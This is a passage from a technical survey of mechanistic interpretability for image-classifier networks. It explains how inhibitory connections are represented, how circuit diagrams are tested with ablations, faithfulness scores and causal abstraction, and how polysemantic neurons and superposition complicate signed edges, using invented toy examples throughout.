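| Wheel and window | 1.1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Wheel, window and snout | −0.1 | 0.48 | 0 |

The attack by the snout is visible even when there is no car, because the logistic function has no flat part at zero.

Potyka also proved that, for weights of 1 and −1, the strengths behave as one would expect in a debate. For example, an additional attacker can only weaken an argument, and an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. These properties give a reason to call a negative weight an "attack", but some of them depend on the logistic function. In the strict form of the first property, an active attacker always lowers the argument's strength, except at the extremes of 0 and 1. With ReLU, this fails whenever the neuron is already off.

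Potyka mentions that the translation could also use ReLU, but the strengths between 0 and 1 that he uses are easier to interpret. For a convolutional network, size is the bigger obstacle. Each position of each channel would be a separate argument, and the last convolutional layer of VGG16 alone has 512 channels of 14 × 14 positions, or 100,352 arguments. An exact translation keeps all of the network's complexity, and Potyka acknowledges that large networks remain hard to understand in this form.

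Later work either reuses the definitions or simplifies the network first. *Neuro-Argumentative Learning with Case-Based Reasoning* (2025) and *Deep Arguing* (2026) both calculate strengths as Potyka does. *ILLC* (2025) describes SpArX, which compresses a fully connected network before turning it into arguments, and ProtoArgNet, which works inside convolutional networks and builds arguments from image regions typical of each class. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) also applies argumentation to images.

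### Deep Argumentative Explanations

In *Deep Argumentative Explanations*, Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2020) explain one answer at a time instead of translating the network exactly. They choose a few layers and treat neurons, or groups of neurons, as arguments. They then decide which arguments support or attack which others, and how strongly, and show the user the strongest arguments, each with a picture or a group of words.

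In their introductory example, an earlier neuron supports a later one if its attribution (activation times weight) is positive, and attacks it if the attribution is negative. For a convolutional network that classifies text, they instead use layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a neuron's output among its inputs:

share of input i = output × (activation of i × weight of i) / (the sum of activation × weight over all inputs)

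In the example of the car with a half-hidden snout, wheel, window and snout contribute 0.8, 0.6 and −0.6, and the output is 0.5. Their shares are 0.5, 0.375 and −0.375, which add up to the output. Albini and colleagues want this property because an argument's strength then equals its support minus its attacks. But the formula achieves it by spreading the bias over the inputs. Removing the snout would raise the output by 0.6, from 0.5 to 1.1, not by 0.375. With the dog in the parked car, the output is 0, so all the shares are 0 and the snout no longer counts as an attacker, though it still would under the simpler definition.

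Albini and colleagues' version for VGG16 connects pixels to the 512 channels of the last convolutional layer, and those channels to the predicted class. One graph had 1,472,224 arguments, but the user sees eight channels at a time. They left attacks out of this version for simplicity, and because they thought attack plays no natural role in ImageNet. Hesse and colleagues' patch tests on two ImageNet classifiers contradict the second reason.

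The paper adds a third relation, critical support, for a small network that predicts reoffending. An input gives critical support if the later neuron would be off without it. A wheel gives critical support to the car neuron only if there is no window. The paper doesn't define critical attack, but the same idea would describe the snout of the dog in the parked car, because removing the snout turns the neuron on.

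Albini and colleagues also tested whether the explanations reflect what happens inside the network. They found that similar inputs with similar outputs can have quite different inner activations, differing by 19% to 41% on average. When they compared only inputs whose inner activations were also similar, the explanations differed by 32% to 56% less. This is a weak test because they calculate the strengths from those same activations.

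A user study with 72 people covered only the text classifier, which sorts news articles into four topics. Each hidden neuron was shown as a cloud of the phrases that excite it. When people saw only the strongest supporter and the strongest attacker of the predicted topic, they identified the topic in over 80% of cases. When they saw a neuron's word cloud and had to choose between a word that supports the neuron and one that attacks it, they chose the supporting word 85% of the time. They also rated the explanations as giving more insight into the network than those from LIME and SHAP, two common methods that score only the inputs.

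These results suggest that people without expertise can follow such explanations, but they provide less evidence about attacks. The supporter alone may have been enough to identify the topic, and the study used only articles that the network classified with a probability above 95%, where strong attacks on the answer are probably rare.

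## Checking a diagram against the network

Connection diagrams, rules and argument graphs are hypotheses about a network. A researcher may have mislabelled a neuron, drawn a connection that does not exist or given a real one the wrong sign, and the result can still look sensible. Tests range from comparing the hypothesis's answers with the network's, which is easy but catches few of these mistakes, to rebuilding part of the network from scratch.

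### The same answers by different steps

Comparing an explanation's outputs with the network's measures fidelity, which is how often the two agree. Faithfulness is stricter because it requires the explanation to match the steps the network takes to reach its output. Two small invented networks show the difference. Each has two inputs, wheel and snout, which are 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not.

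Direct network: car = ReLU(wheel − snout)

Indirect network: clash = ReLU(wheel + snout − 1), then car = ReLU(wheel − clash)

| Picture | Direct network: car | Indirect network: clash | Indirect network: car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Snout | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel and snout | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the direct network, the snout inhibits the car neuron. In the indirect network, the snout has no direct connection to the car neuron but helps to excite a clash neuron, which fires only when a wheel and a snout appear together and then inhibits the car neuron. A diagram of the indirect network would therefore have perfect fidelity to the direct network on these four pictures, even though it describes steps that the direct network doesn't take.

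More varied pictures can sometimes expose the error. If the wheel and the snout are each half visible (0.5), the direct network outputs 0 and the indirect network outputs 0.5. But some pairs of networks give the same output for every possible input, so comparing outputs can never distinguish them.

The problem also seems to occur in practice. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* replicates the main results on language models trained to have mostly zero weights. The circuits explain the models' performance on narrow tasks, but the post presents evidence that they do not match the models' true computations.

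### Removing nodes and connections

Ablating a node tests whether the network depends on it. If switching off the snout neuron never changed the car neuron, even on tense images, then either the diagram would be wrong or another neuron would have the same effect. The test reveals little about the edges because it cuts all of the neuron's outgoing connections at once, so a diagram with the right neurons but randomly drawn edges would pass.

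A similar weakness affects experiments that keep a circuit and ablate everything else. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), most studies keep every outgoing connection of the components they select. Signals can then travel along connections that the diagram leaves out, which makes the circuit look better than it is. Keeping only the connections in the diagram is a stricter test.

To test a single edge, a researcher can set its weights to zero or multiply them by −1, leaving all other weights unchanged. The invented car neuron from the earlier sections has a snout weight of −1.2, and these edits change its output as follows.

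| Picture | Unchanged | Snout connection deleted | Snout connection reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car, no dog | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Dog in the parked car | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Dog on grass | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

If the diagram showed inhibition but the connection was excitatory, deleting it would lower the car neuron's pre-activation instead of raising it. This would reveal a sign error caused by overlooking a negative scale in batch normalisation. If the edge came from a correlation between two unconnected neurons, there would be no connection to delete, so the car neuron's pre-activation would not change.

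Reversing a connection's sign helps when deleting the connection has no visible effect. In the picture of a dog on grass, the car neuron is off with or without the connection, but reversing the sign turns the neuron on. Reversal is also a more drastic edit than deletion, because it sends later layers a car signal they would not normally receive from such a picture. It is therefore better to measure the car neuron than the network's final answer.

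### Predicting an edit in advance

An edit is more convincing if the researcher writes down the expected effect beforehand, because people can find an explanation for almost any result afterwards. Olah and colleagues consider circuits falsifiable because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if they edit its weights. A good prediction covers the direction and size of the effect and the images on which the edit should change nothing.

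Olah's *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* reports that removing the detector for right-facing heads and necks from the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. This fits the diagram, but it could also happen if the detector mattered for animals in general. Animals facing left are a better test because the left-facing and right-facing pathways inhibit each other, so removing one should leave the other at least as strong as before.

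### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

The most demanding of these tests is to rebuild the mechanism using only one's understanding of it. *Curve Circuits* did this for the curve detectors in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. Olah made the first version and Cammarata expanded it. A small Python program set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers. Rohin Shah, summarising the work in the Alignment Newsletter, writes that it involved around 50,000 parameters and that the author chose the weights without looking at the original network.

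The design builds up curves in stages:

1. Gabor filters, which respond to edges and stripes at a particular orientation, combine into rough line detectors.
2. The rough line detectors combine into proper line detectors and early curve detectors.
3. The lines and early curves combine into the final curve detectors.

At each stage, the positive weights follow the shape that the neuron detects, as in the natural curve detectors. Each family consists of rotated copies of roughly the same neuron, so a reader who understands one copy can work out the others. Shah estimates that this symmetry reduces what there is to understand by a factor of about 50, from 50,000 parameters to the equivalent of 1,000.

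The researchers compared the artificial neurons with the natural ones by measuring how both respond to synthetic curves. *Curve Detectors* had introduced this test for the natural neurons, using drawn curves that vary in orientation and radius. Some of these drawings excited a neuron up to 24 standard deviations above its average on the image dataset. Tight curves excited it over a wider range of orientations than shallow ones, because a tight curve contains more orientations. *Curve Circuits* reports that the artificial neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

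This is strong evidence that the researchers understood how to build a curve detector from simpler parts. If they had combined the wrong orientations, or combined them in the wrong places, the imitation would probably have responded most to the wrong curves. The rebuild is weaker evidence that they understood everything InceptionV1 does with these neurons. Shah notes that the artificial detectors are not robust to colours and textures, whereas the natural ones are largely unaffected by both. The natural circuit must therefore contain something the imitation lacks, which can't be found by testing with curves that vary only in radius and orientation.

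The natural neurons also have flaws that a tidy design might not reproduce. *Curve Detectors* found that barely visible changes to a curve can shift the activation by several standard deviations. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that their evidence does not fully rule out rare cases in which something other than a curve makes the neurons fire.

A further test is to remove the natural curve neurons and put the artificial ones in their place. Shah's summary does not cover this step, but Neel Nanda, a researcher who mainly studies language models, writes in *200 COP in MI* that the artificial neurons "(mostly)" recovered the original performance. He gives no figures, and the result is hard to interpret without knowing how much damage the removal did on its own:

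share recovered = (accuracy with artificial neurons − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with natural neurons − accuracy with none)

Suppose the network scores 70% with its natural curve neurons, 68% with none and 69.5% with the artificial ones. The artificial neurons then recover 75% of the 2 points lost. The 68% figure is needed for comparison because 69.5% looks almost perfect on its own, even though a network with no curve neurons scores nearly as well. Nanda lists extensions as open problems, including adding colour, measuring how much performance a better imitation can recover, and hand-coding other circuits.

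### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Few circuits are regular enough to rebuild by hand, so researchers usually test a circuit by ablating parts of the network. They look for three properties. A faithful circuit behaves like the full network on the task, a complete one contains everything the network uses for it, and a minimal one contains nothing superfluous. "Faithful" has a weaker meaning here than above, because the usual score compares only outputs. A common version, with everything outside the circuit ablated, is:

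faithfulness score = (result of the circuit − result of an empty circuit) / (result of the full network − result of an empty circuit)

Suppose a circuit for the car neuron includes the wheel and window but omits the snout, and the result being measured is the neuron's output. For an image of a car without a dog, the circuit and the network both give 1.1, so the score is 1. For a car with a half-hidden snout, the network gives 0.5 and the circuit still gives 1.1, so the score is 2.2. For the dog in the parked car, the network and the empty circuit both give 0, so the denominator is zero and the score is undefined.

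*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) notes that scores above 1 occur in practice. A missing inhibitor is one possible cause, so such a score is worth investigating. Averaging can hide these scores. For example, a circuit that scores 1.6 on one image and 0.4 on another has an average of 1. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns more generally that averages can hide failures on individual inputs.

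Tests on a single class are especially likely to miss inhibition. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* pruned AlexNet separately for individual categories. In the median case, 5% of the connections were enough to reach 85% of the unpruned network's accuracy on the test. The researchers hypothesise that the full network needs inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways. If they are right, a circuit for one category can work well without its inhibitory connections because nothing is competing with it. This is another reason to include other classes and tense images in the tests.

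To test completeness, researchers instead remove the circuit from the network and measure how much performance is left. Suppose a network has two identical wheel neurons, and either is enough to turn the car neuron fully on. A circuit with only one of them gets a perfect faithfulness score. But when we remove that circuit, the network can still recognise cars through the other wheel neuron, so the circuit was incomplete.

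Minimality can conflict with completeness. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single component makes it unfaithful. A circuit with both wheel neurons is not minimal, because it stays faithful when we remove either one. Removing one leaves a circuit that is minimal but incomplete. The two possible minimal circuits are equally good, and which one an algorithm finds may depend on the order in which it tries the neurons. The paper also reports that, on a traffic-sign network, circuits that appear faithful on sampled inputs can fail when the input changes slightly.

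Papers define these terms differently, so scores with the same name are not always comparable. Kwon and colleagues, for instance, describe completeness as requiring every node in the circuit to be necessary, which is closer to minimality. As *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* points out, faithfulness and completeness scores reflect only the model's final performance, so they do not guarantee that a circuit matches the internal computation.

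### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that seemingly insignificant changes to an ablation can greatly change a circuit's score. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model into components
- whether to ablate nodes, connections or whole paths
- what value to put in place of the original
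- which positions in the text to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same methodological choices. In their main case study, on GPT-2, the original researchers had defined a circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole nodes. Miller and colleagues conclude that published scores reflect the researchers' methods as well as the circuit.

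Their experiments are on language models, but the same reasoning applies to images. Replacing an activation with its mean removes only the information that varies among the images used to compute the mean. Suppose the wheel neuron is at 1 when a wheel is visible and 0 otherwise, and we ablate it on an image of a car with a visible wheel. If all the comparison images also show cars with visible wheels, the mean is 1, and the ablation changes nothing. If only one comparison image in ten has a wheel, the mean is 0.1, and the ablation lowers the car neuron's pre-activation by 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The first set tests how the network distinguishes one car from another, and the second tests how it recognises a car at all. Both tests are valid, but a score means little unless the researcher reports the comparison images.

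Removing one concept from a photograph is harder than corrupting a sentence, where one can replace a name and keep the rest. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which tests individual connections in vision transformers, removes a concept by outlining part of a picture and having software fill in the gap. For the car neuron, the ideal pair would be the photograph of the dog in the parked car and the same photograph with only the dog removed.

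### Causal abstraction

The strictest formal criterion is causal abstraction. It treats the diagram as a small program and matches each of its variables to a neuron or group of neurons. The diagram passes if changing its variables always has the same effect as making the corresponding changes in the network.

The usual change is an interchange, in which a researcher runs the network on one picture (the base) but replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another picture (the source). The researcher then makes the same swap in the diagram and compares the results.

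Suppose a researcher proposes the diagram of the indirect network for the direct one. The diagram calculates two variables, "clash", which is 1 if a wheel and a snout are both present, and "car", which is 1 if there is a wheel and no clash. The researcher matches "clash" to the snout neuron. The diagram and the network give the same answers on all four pictures, as shown earlier. Zero ablation does not expose the mistake either, because the network's car neuron fires whenever there is a wheel if the snout neuron is set to 0, and the diagram's "car" is 1 whenever there is a wheel if "clash" is set to 0.

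An interchange does expose it. The base picture in this table shows only a wheel.

| Source picture | Snout neuron's value in the source | Network after the swap | "Clash" in the source | Diagram after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | Car | 0 | Car |
| Wheel | 0 | Car | 0 | Car |
| Snout | 1 | No car | 0 | Car |
| Wheel and snout | 1 | No car | 1 | No car |

When the source shows only a snout, the snout neuron is on but there is no clash, so the network and the diagram can disagree. They disagree on only two of the 16 combinations of base and source, so this wrong diagram would still score 87.5%. The correct diagram, "car if wheel and not snout", with its snout variable matched to the snout neuron, agrees with the network on all 16.

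A diagram that links the picture directly to the answer passes the test if its answers are right, because it has no inner steps that could be wrong. Real activations take many values, not just 0 and 1, so a diagram that marks concepts only as present or absent will rarely match them exactly.

Causal scrubbing, a related method, replaces activations along separate paths through the network. Miller and colleagues consider it rigorous but often impractical, because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. Nanda suggests applying it to the curve circuit but expects this to be difficult, because precisely controlled inputs are much harder to create for images than for text.

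### Networks with a known mechanism

Researchers don't know the right answer for an ordinary network, so it is useful to try these tests first on a network whose mechanism is known. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe two ways to make such a network. Researchers can compile a program into the network's weights, or train the network with interchanges until its inner steps follow a chosen causal structure.

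Vision has small examples, such as the motion detector whose weights Hesse and colleagues set by hand. The artificial curve detectors would make a larger benchmark in which the sign of every connection is known. A method that missed the inhibitory edges in such a network could hardly be trusted to find them in ResNet-50.

A circuit that people have already found by hand is a less certain benchmark. *MechRL* (2026) checks what fraction of such a circuit an automatic method recovers, and treats a good match as evidence that the method has found the real mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work that warns against relying on this. Two circuits can share many components without both being faithful, so the new circuit still needs to be tested directly. The human analysis may also have missed something.

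### Controls

The standard control for an ablation is to remove a random set of neurons of the same size. A fair random set also matches the circuit's neurons in layer and typical activation. *MechRL* also applies this control to connections, replacing a circuit's edges with a random subgraph that has the same number of edges. If the random subgraph works just as well, the particular edges do not matter.

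One random set could be unusual by chance. If a circuit matters no more than a random set, its effect has a 1 in 11 chance of being larger than those of all ten random sets. With 19 random sets, the chance is 1 in 20.

Experiments that paste something into a picture need a control that looks just as unnatural, such as the random patches of Hesse and colleagues.

Researchers should also test a diagram on images they did not use to build it, because a search over thousands of connections will find some that fit one set of photographs by chance. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) includes a good check for this. The researchers extracted one circuit for a neuron's response to dogs and another for its response to metal cylinders. They then mixed the images, split them randomly in half and extracted a circuit for each half. These two circuits were nearly identical, so chance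 differences between sets of images do not explain why the dog and cylinder circuits differed. *Certified Circuits* guarantees that a circuit's components stay the same under limited changes to the dataset.

Repeating the search with new random seeds shows whether the method is stable on one network, while retraining the network from new starting weights shows whether the relation is typical of networks trained on the task. A connection that appears in only one of five trained networks may still be real, but it applies only to that network.

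Compensation, in which other pathways take over after an ablation, is the hardest thing to control for. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) shows how much a network can compensate when it is retrained. The researchers divided the weights of three convolutional networks into ten intervals by size, ablated the neurons for one interval at a time, and then trained the network further. They repeated the experiment with ten random ablations as controls.

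When the top 10% of neurons by absolute weight were removed, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 fell to about 10% accuracy on a ten-class dataset, which is chance level, and did not recover after 20 rounds of retraining. After any other removal, the networks recovered and sometimes became more accurate than before. Retraining can build replacements for removed neurons, so recovery does not show that those neurons were unused. To find out which neurons a network was using, researchers have to measure the drop in accuracy before any retraining.

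Compensation can also happen without retraining, as with the two identical wheel neurons. Removing each neuron alone and then both together reveals it, because the joint effect is much larger than the sum of the separate ones. But a layer of 512 channels has 130,816 pairs to test. Measuring the next neuron's pre-activation takes less computation, because the loss of a single input still shows there.

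## Neurons that carry several concepts at once

Most connection diagrams and rules give each neuron one label, but InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 (channel 55 of the mixed4e layer) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues concluded that these have no subtle feature in common, since feature visualisation produced a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. A neuron that responds to several unrelated concepts is called "polysemantic".

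If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the connection stands for 5 × 5 = 25 relations between concepts. At any given position the connection has only one weight, so all 25 relations have the same sign there, and that sign is unlikely to make sense for all of them.

Neurons that carry several concepts seem to be most common in late layers. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, scored the neurons of a ResNet-50 by whether the images that most excite a neuron fall into distinct groups. The score is high if the groups are well separated, match labelled categories and differ in meaning according to CLIP. Neurons in later layers scored substantially higher than those in earlier ones. This makes it harder to diagram the connections between concepts such as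 wheels and snouts, because one would look for those concepts in the late layers.

### What a second meaning does to an edge

Suppose the snout neuron in the invented example also fires for the fronts of cars. Its weight to the car neuron is still −1.2, so the front of a car now lowers the car neuron's pre-activation by 1.2. The snout neuron still inhibits the car neuron, but the edge between them no longer represents a relation between only two concepts, because "snout inhibits car" now also means "car front inhibits car".

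Training could compensate with a second neuron, such as a grille neuron that fires only for car fronts and has a weight of +1.7 to the car neuron.

| Picture | Snout neuron | Grille neuron | Joint effect on the car neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog's snout | 1 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Car front | 1 | 1 | −1.2 + 1.7 = +0.5 |

A car front now excites the car neuron by a net 0.5, but a diagram of neurons would show only the separate edges of −1.2 and +1.7. Ablation would not reveal the problem, because the connection and its sign are both right and only the snout neuron's label is misleading. Switching off that neuron on a photograph of a car front raises the car neuron's pre-activation by 1.2, as expected from the diagram.

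The edge is −1.2 on both the dog images and the car images, so calculating it separately for each set doesn't help either. To find the effect of a car front, one has to add up the contributions of all the neurons that carry that concept.

### More concepts than neurons

Olah and colleagues thought they had found a network spreading a concept out in this way, which they called superposition. InceptionV1 has a car neuron in layer mixed4c, but the next layer spreads the car feature across several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a pure car neuron before mixing the feature with others, they described polysemantic neurons as "in some sense, deliberate".

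Carrying several concepts per neuron would let the network use fewer neurons. A layer of *n* neurons can have at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. The drawback is interference, where each concept slightly activates the directions of others. This matters little if the concepts rarely occur together. For example, a later layer can distinguish whether the dog neurons are responding to a dog or a car, as long as the picture does not contain both.

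A network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as the title of the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* suggests. If we ignore ReLU, two neurons could store wheel + snout and wheel − snout. Both neurons are polysemantic, but there are as many neurons as concepts, and half the neurons' sum is exactly "wheel". Superposition requires more concepts than neurons, so some interference is unavoidable.

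### Inhibition that cancels interference

Superposition can produce negative weights between concepts that have nothing to do with each other. An invented code shows how. It stores six concepts in four neurons by giving each concept a different pair: wheel activates neurons 1 and 2, violin 1 and 3, teapot 1 and 4, flower 2 and 3, bridge 2 and 4, and snout 3 and 4. A neuron in the next layer can recover "wheel" with

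wheel = ReLU(0.5 × (n1 + n2 − n3 − n4))

| Picture | n1, n2, n3, n4 | Result with only the positive weights | Result with all the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Violin | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Snout | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel and violin | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Wheel and snout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |

Without the negative weights, a violin would half activate the later wheel neuron. The weight from neuron 3 cancels this, although violins are not evidence against wheels. (A negative bias could also silence the violin. But ReLU(n1 + n2 − 1) gives 0 for a half-visible wheel, where the version with negative weights gives 0.5.)

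The snout is more troublesome because it activates both neurons with negative weights. This lowers the wheel neuron's pre-activation by 1 and turns the neuron off when a snout and a wheel are both in the picture. It counts as inhibition whether we look at weights, attributions or experiments, but it happens only because "snout" was assigned the two neurons that "wheel" does not use. If snout and bridge swapped codes, bridges would inhibit the wheel neuron instead.

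Common sense does not reliably identify these accidental relations. Interference between two concepts does the least harm to a network when they seldom appear together, as with snouts and car wheels. The presence of one such concept is also good evidence that the other is absent, so an inhibitory edge from snout to wheel would look sensible even if it came entirely from how the network stores the two concepts.

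### Small networks trained to share neurons

Hamblin and colleagues tested whether training produces inhibition of this kind. Their first task was to compute the absolute value of each of six inputs. The exact solution needs two hidden neurons per input, one for positive values and one for negative values:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

They trained networks with 12, 10, 8 and 6 hidden neurons. Only the 12-neuron network had enough neurons for all the inputs. Each input was zero 99% of the time, so two inputs were rarely active together. Because such sparse data make training unreliable, for each size they trained from 1,000 random initialisations and kept the best network.

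They then set one input to 1 or −1, left the other five at zero, and measured how much excitation and inhibition each output received from the hidden layer. In the network with 12 hidden neurons, the active input excited its own output and had no effect on the others. In the smaller networks, it also excited and inhibited the other five outputs, which it should not have affected. Excitation exceeded inhibition only at the correct output, so the answers were still right.

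In the second task, the networks received six pairs of inputs and had to compute XOR for each pair. This task needs inhibition even when there are enough hidden neurons to handle each pair separately. One hidden neuron computes OR and excites the output, and another computes AND and inhibits the output when both inputs are on. The network with 12 hidden neurons had exactly this pattern. When the hidden layer was smaller, outputs also received excitation and inhibition from unrelated pairs.

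The two kinds of inhibition look alike in the attributions because both appear as strong excitation and strong inhibition of the same neuron, the criterion Hamblin and colleagues use to select tense images. We can tell them apart in the toy networks because we know which inputs matter for which output, but for a neuron in InceptionV1, that is what the researcher is trying to find out.

Hamblin and colleagues also checked the networks on every combination of inputs. The networks with 12 hidden neurons made no errors, but the smaller ones did worse the more features were active at once. The invented code has the same problem, since a picture with both a wheel and a snout is read as having neither.

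### The same images for many neurons

To look for superposition in InceptionV1, Hamblin and colleagues reasoned that interference should affect many neurons at once. An image that excites and inhibits one neuron for a real reason should leave most others alone. They took 20 random neurons in each of several layers, selected a set of images for each neuron, and calculated how much the sets differ:

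U = number of different images in all the sets together / (number of neurons × images per neuron)

With 20 neurons, U is 1 if no image appears twice and 1/20 = 0.05 if every neuron has the same set. U was close to 1 in every layer for the images that activated each neuron most. For the images with the largest total attributions, positive and negative, it fell substantially in the deeper layers. Measuring the total by the square root of the summed squares, which gives less weight to many small contributions, reduced the fall somewhat. Directions found by cluster analysis showed the same pattern as single neurons.

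Hamblin and colleagues also looked at the images that ranked among the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 neurons. Most of these images show one prominent thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle. The researchers take this as support for superposition, because it makes it less likely that the images simply contain many concepts.

The fall in U is consistent with superposition but does not establish it, because the shared images may be ones that produce strong activity in general. A dog's face, for example, has eyes, ears, fur and a snout. If the earlier layer has a separate neuron for each, the image will activate many of them strongly, and any later neuron with weights of both signs will receive a lot of excitation and inhibition. Dividing each image's attributions by the total activity of the earlier layer would help to rule this out.

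### A dispute about the original examples

Cammarata, who co-wrote the 2020 article, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that its explanation of InceptionV1, superposition, was wrong. He and Olah had thought the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later layers to retrieve. But Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit of this type. He now attributes the circuit to ordinary generalisation.

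Cammarata has also changed his mind about the cat and car neuron. He now explains its responses by a V shape that cats and cars share, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). This contradicts the 2020 article. Pictures of V shapes without cats or cars would test his explanation, as would cat faces and car fronts altered to remove the V. If Cammarata is right, "V shape" would be a better label and the neuron's edges would make more sense.

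His most important evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. He and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of the original model. He reports that after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Smaller versions had neurons for broader concepts, such as one for all cars, instead of neurons for arbitrary mixtures of concepts.

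This distinction matters for signed edges because a negative edge from a broad vehicle neuron to a dog neuron is imprecise but still meaningful, whereas an edge from an arbitrary mixture of vehicles and violins may not be. The retrained networks are good evidence that having too few neurons does not inevitably produce arbitrary-looking mixtures. But anyone explaining the original InceptionV1 still faces the problem, and Cammarata finds that its late layers are also messy when he retrains it unchanged. Calculating U for the improved version would be informative, because if U fell just as much in a network with clean neurons, superposition would be a poor explanation for the fall.

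The critics quoted in the news report are more concerned with Cammarata's wider claims about language models. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

Two later studies of language models partly support Cammarata. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which Cammarata co-authored, found that most neurons have either a single role or one that accounts for nearly all their effect, although some are genuinely polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron adds the name "John" in answers about who wrote a Gospel and in answers about John the Ripper, a password-cracking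 program, so it has the same effect on unrelated inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

If image classifiers behave similarly, the 25 possible relations would rarely all matter for the same image, and a researcher could at least work out which meaning is active. But even when only one meaning is active, the sign of a relation may not make sense, as the snout neuron's response to car fronts shows.

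### Splitting a neuron by what excites it

One way to handle a neuron with several meanings is to split it. *PURE* (2024), a method by Dreyer and colleagues, does this using the fact that different meanings tend to reach a neuron through different connections. For each image that excites the neuron, a partial backward pass calculates how much neurons in earlier layers contributed. The method groups images with similar contributions and gives each group its own version of the neuron. In one example, it separates a neuron for dogs and mazes into a dog feature and a maze feature.

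Grouping images by their contributions has an advantage over grouping them by appearance, because two pictures can look different but excite the neuron for the same reason. In tests on ResNets, Dreyer and colleagues found that the split features were easier to interpret than either the original neurons or the features from methods that split neurons by activations. They measured interpretability using other large models. Deciding how many groups to make remains difficult. *SPICE*, which presents a newer clustering method, criticises earlier approaches for fixing the number by hand and relying on rules specific to one architecture.

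In a connection diagram, splitting a neuron is most useful for the edges that lead into it. The cat-face version of 4e:55 would get its excitation from eyes and whiskers, and the car version from parts of cars. Both versions would keep the same outgoing weights, because the next layer receives only one number from the neuron, whatever produced it. If we split the invented snout neuron, for example, the snout version and the car-front version would each have an edge of −1.2 to the car neuron. The diagram would still need the grille neuron's +1.7 edge to show that a car front excites the car neuron.

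### Edges between directions

Another repair is to use directions, or weighted mixtures of neurons, as the nodes. This adds up the contributions of several neurons before anyone reads the sign. Olah and colleagues write the formula for such an edge, given earlier as a sum, with the weights between the layers as a matrix W:

edge from a to b = **a** W **b**ᵀ

Suppose the later layer has no pure car neuron, and "car" is the average of two neurons, r and s. Then **b** is (0.5, 0.5). The earlier layer consists of the snout neuron and the grille neuron from before, with these weights:

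| | To neuron r | To neuron s |
|---|---|---|
| From the snout neuron | −1.4 | −1.0 |
| From the grille neuron | 2.0 | 1.4 |

A dog's snout activates only the first neuron, so its direction is (1, 0). Multiplying by W gives (−1.4, −1.0), which averages −1.2. A car front activates both neurons, so its direction is (1, 1). Multiplying by W gives (0.6, 0.4), which averages +0.5. The two edges now have the signs we want, although both weights from the first neuron are negative. In a convolutional layer, we would repeat the calculation for every offset, which again gives a grid of weights.

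The two ends of the edge need different kinds of vector. At the earlier end, **a** is what the concept adds to the layer's activations. At the later end, **b** is the weight each neuron gets when the network or the researcher reads out the concept. In the code with four neurons, a wheel adds (1, 1, 0, 0), but the neuron that recovers it uses the weights (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5). Using (1, 1, 0, 0) for both would make a violin seem to excite the wheel concept and a snout seem to have no effect on it, whereas the correct values are 0 for the violin and −1 for the snout.

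Using directions also does not remove the effects of interference. That −1 from snout to wheel is an edge between two perfectly labelled concepts, but it comes only from how the concepts are encoded. Transcoders and similar tools for finding directions have the same problem. Researchers studying language models call such edges interference weights.

The formula also introduces error by ignoring the ReLU at neurons r and s. Suppose a concept lowers r by 1 and raises s by 0.4. Its edge to "car" is 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.3. But if r is already off, lowering it further changes nothing, and the concept raises "car" by 0.2. The edge between the directions then has the wrong sign for that image, even though the weights to r and s are both correct.

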